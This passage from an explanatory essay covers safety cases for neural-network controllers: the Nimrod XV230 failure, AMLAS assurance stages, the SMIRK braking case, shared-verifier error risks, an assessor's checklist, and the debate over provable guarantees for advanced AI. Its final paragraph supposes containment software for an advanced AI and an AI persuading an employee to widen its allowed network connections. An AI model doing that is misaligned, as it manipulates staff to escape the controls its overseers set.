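At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and, according to Haddon-Cave, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry's team later classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

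The Military Aviation Authority lists several entries in the safety case that looked complete but were false. The safety case recorded a fire detection and suppression system in the compartment, which had neither. It described the hot-air pipe as used only during engine start, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet was having about one leak a fortnight. Everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

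Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

The Nimrod accident is evidence that unfinished work can be missed or ignored even when it is recorded as open. It is not evidence about neural networks or formal proofs, because the aircraft had no neural network and its safety case did not rest on a formal proof. BAE Systems had recorded H73 as open, but the people who signed either did not see the label or did not act on it. Similarly, the disclaimer in the 2021 paper on learned certificates did not stop later authors from overstating its results, although the disclaimer was public and BAE Systems kept its figures from the customer.

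Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them, but rename them "risk cases". He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short and involve the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also agreed with two York academics, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe.

Two of the traps Kelly described fit learned controllers well. Authors may claim to have dealt with every hazard and simply point to the hazard log, although its contents are more complicated than the claim suggests. They may also write what Kelly calls an apologetic safety case, building the best argument they can from whatever evidence they already have. A developer who has a proof about the network alone will be tempted to make it the centre of the case, even if the main risk lies in the camera.

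### What guidance asks of machine learning

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe its six stages, which produce 34 items of evidence:

1. Decide what the learned component has to contribute to the safety of the whole system.
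2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for that component.
3. Collect data that match the requirements, and set some aside for verification.
4. Train the model and check it on internal test data.
5. Verify the model by formal methods, or by tests on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install the model in the system and test the whole in its intended surroundings.

AMLAS allows a formal proof as evidence but does not require one. A proof about the network alone belongs in stage 5, and a safety-case author who offers one must still complete all of stage 6. A closed-loop proof could support stage 6 if its model of the vehicle and surroundings is good enough.

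Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, report that ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469 recommend, but do not require, formal methods for high-risk systems. Other industries are further behind. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not yet consider neural networks in the systems that keep a plant safe.

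Aviation regulators are working on their own guidance. Borg and colleagues mention an initiative by the European regulator, EASA, and *Science of Safe AI* lists a roadmap from its American counterpart, the FAA. Both regulators face the specification problem that Collins Aerospace pointed out.

Under the documents that Fink and colleagues describe, three people develop the specification. A safety engineer states what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into limits on the process, and a specialist in formal methods writes the limits as a formula. Suppose the safety engineer requires that a temperature never go above 60°C. The final formula might state that the network never turns on the heater above 55°C. A verifier can check this formula on the network alone, but it doesn't guarantee the original requirement, because heat already in the pipes could still push the temperature past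 60°C. Fink and colleagues expect the three to need several rounds of revision before they agree on a valid specification.

Some requirements are never written as formulas. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. "Brake for pedestrians" is an example, since nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

### A published case for pedestrian braking

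Borg and colleagues tried AMLAS on this task with SMIRK, an open-source system that recognises pedestrians and brakes for them in an industry-grade driving simulator. They published the software and what they call a complete safety case for its learned component, so outsiders can inspect the argument as well as the conclusion.

At stage 5 they relied on testing, because it was much more mature than formal verification for networks of this kind. The safety case therefore contains no formal guarantee of the network's behaviour, and they have no promised proof left to deliver. Besides testing the network on stored pictures, they ran the whole braking system in the simulator, since many safety violations do not show up when engineers test the network alone. A separate check looks for inputs unlike the training data.

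The argument leaves out claims that a car maker would need. It covers a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions and excludes deliberate attacks, and all the work was done in simulation. The paper warns that synthetic training pictures are particularly weak as negative examples, which are pictures where the system should not detect a pedestrian. This is presumably because a simulator contains only the objects somebody put there. Simulated tests cannot show how often a real car would brake hard for a statue or poster that nobody modelled.

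"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" suggests that others could use its case as a starting point for studying wider driving conditions, without promising a later guarantee. The title is the least careful part of the paper because it omits the simulator and the minimal conditions, both of which the abstract mentions.

### Five guarantees that all have to hold

A safety case often needs several guarantees at once. For the taxiing aircraft from the first section, there might be five:

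- The network estimates the aircraft's position accurately from every picture that the camera model allows.
- With accurate estimates, the steering keeps the aircraft on the runway.
- A monitor detects every picture that the camera model does not cover.
- After an alarm, the aircraft stops before it leaves the runway.
- Rounding in the onboard computer does not change any of these results.

Suppose an assessor thinks that each guarantee has a probability of 0.9 of being sound, and that errors in one are independent of errors in the others. The probability that all five hold is

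0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

To be 90 per cent confident in all five, the assessor would need about 98 per cent confidence in each. The 0.9 is only an illustration, since the record of postponed guarantees is too small to estimate a real figure. If a guarantee is unsound, the aircraft may still be safe, but the safety case no longer shows that it is.

Independence is doubtful if the same verifier produced all five proofs, because one bug could invalidate them together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a bug, and each proof also has its own separate risk that brings the confidence in it down to 90 per cent. Each proof then survives its separate risk with probability 0.9/0.95, and all five hold with probability

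0.95 × (0.9/0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.72.

| Source of the errors | All five hold | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each proof | 59% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half from a shared verifier | 72% | 5% |
| Entirely from a shared verifier | 90% | 10% |

Sharing a verifier raises the chance that every guarantee holds, because errors occur together instead of being spread across cases. The danger, shown in the last column, is that all the guarantees fail at once. The monitor and the emergency stop are there to protect the aircraft if the proof about the network is wrong. With independent errors, all three would almost certainly not fail together, but a bug in the shared verifier could undermine both backups along with the network proof.

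The possibility of a bug in a shared verifier also means that one false proof casts more doubt on the others. If the assessor learns that one of the five proofs is false, but not why, the probability that the other four hold is 66 per cent when errors are independent and 40 per cent when half of the risk comes from the verifier.

Checking a result with a second verifier helps only if that verifier is separate from the first. Two verifiers that are each wrong one time in ten would both be wrong one time in a hundred if their errors were independent. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both relied on auto_LiRPA, so their errors were not independent.

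### An assessor's checks

An assessor can check a cited guarantee in the following order. The first checks mostly need careful reading, and if the guarantee fails one, the more laborious later checks may be unnecessary.

1. **Same system and version.** Is the verified network the one in the vehicle, down to the file of weights?
2. **Same property.** Write the claim in the safety case next to the formula that somebody proved. Words such as "safe" and "robust" can hide a large difference.
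3. **Closed loop.** Does the proof cover the vehicle's motion over time, and for how long, or only the network's output?
4. **Assumptions met.** For each assumption, ask what would break it in use and who would notice. Shiny surfaces, for example, broke the Lidar assumption behind the racing car's proofs.
5. **Sound tool.** Which version of the verifier produced the result, what bugs have its developers fixed since, and does the proof allow for rounding?
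6. **A proof that others can recheck.** The best evidence is a proof that a small separate program can check. If there is none, somebody should repeat the verification with an unrelated tool.
7. **A date and an owner for anything postponed.** The safety case should name the person responsible, the date by which the proof is due, and what the operator must not do before then. On the Nimrod, "further work" had no such force.

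A 2019 review, quoted earlier, credited Reluplex with verifying "the safety property" of a network for the ACAS Xu prototype. Suppose a drone manufacturer cites this as evidence that its drone will not collide with other aircraft.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Same system and version | Fails unless the drone carries the 45 prototype networks |
| Same property | Fails, because the ten properties concern single pieces of advice and not the distance between aircraft |
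| Closed loop | Fails, because Reluplex analysed the networks alone |
| Assumptions met | Each property covers only certain encounters, which the manufacturer would have to compare with the drone's real ones |
| Sound tool | Doubtful, because Reluplex rounds and its developers did not guarantee soundness |
| Proof that others can recheck | Partly passes, because the networks are public and newer verifiers can repeat the checks |
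| Date and owner | Fails, because nobody undertook to prove collision avoidance by any date, and Bak and Tran later refuted it |

The second check alone is enough to reject the citation as support for the manufacturer's claim. If the drone did use the prototype networks, its safety case could still fairly cite the Reluplex proofs for the narrower claim that those networks do not give "clear of conflict" as their best-rated advice when an intruder is close ahead and approaching.

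A system could pass all seven checks and still be unsafe, because the property proved may leave out the most important hazard, even if the proof is perfect. Finding missing hazards takes people who know how the vehicle is used, which is why Haddon-Cave wanted aircrew and maintainers involved. No study discussed here tests whether a list like this improves assessors' decisions.

### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

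Researchers also disagree about whether formal guarantees could make far more capable AI safe. Dalrymple and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. Like ARIA's programme, it relies on a mathematical model of the world, a specification and a proof that the AI meets it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further in 2023, calling provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

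Critics answer that a proof about symbols does not rule out danger in the physical world. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. More ambitious guarantees would need models that nobody can build. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, somebody might have to predict what an unknown virus does inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. Even with a perfect model, nobody could take the measurements of a real body that the model would need.

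The critics also doubt that a buyer could use such a proof, because the buyer cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine they received, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less to inspect. The assessor's first check is whether the proof matches the system, and this is much harder when the system's owner has reasons to keep it secret.

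Defenders reply that the critics have chosen an unnecessarily hard version of the task. One could prove, without simulating a body, that a machine will not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That is correct, and such a guarantee may be well worth having, but it is weaker than "never makes anything harmful" because the list omits dangerous sequences that nobody has described yet.

Dalrymple's version can also use a cautious model instead of an exact one. A model of an electricity grid is enough if it includes every plausible behaviour, even if it also includes many that never occur. This seems workable where engineers know the limits of the equipment. It seems much less workable for an AI that talks to people, because nobody knows how to list all the effects a conversation might have.

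The critics expected AI to help find proofs sooner than it would help model the world. Recent progress in AI-written proofs fits that forecast, and it strengthens the case for guarantees about software more than for guarantees about the physical world.

The two sides disagreed less about what was possible in 2025 than their argument suggests. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities, drew on discussions at a conference in Singapore that April, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. It includes guaranteed safety by design as a field worth pursuing, but states that current methods cannot give "strong assurance about frontier system behaviours", meaning the behaviour of the most capable general-purpose AI. Tegmark helped to plan the document and Dalrymple contributed to it, so this was not only the critics' view.

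Song and colleagues describe several ways to get guarantees for part of a system. One is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can handle. They compare this to a physicist, who could write a program for steering a rocket but not one for recognising their own mother. Engineers could also verify small components and combine them, or prove properties of the software around an AI model, such as containment measures.

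In a safety case for an advanced AI system, a developer might therefore prove that the containment software opens only the network connections on an approved list. For now, the claim that the AI will never persuade an employee to add to that list would need the diamond symbol, which marks a claim as not yet supported.
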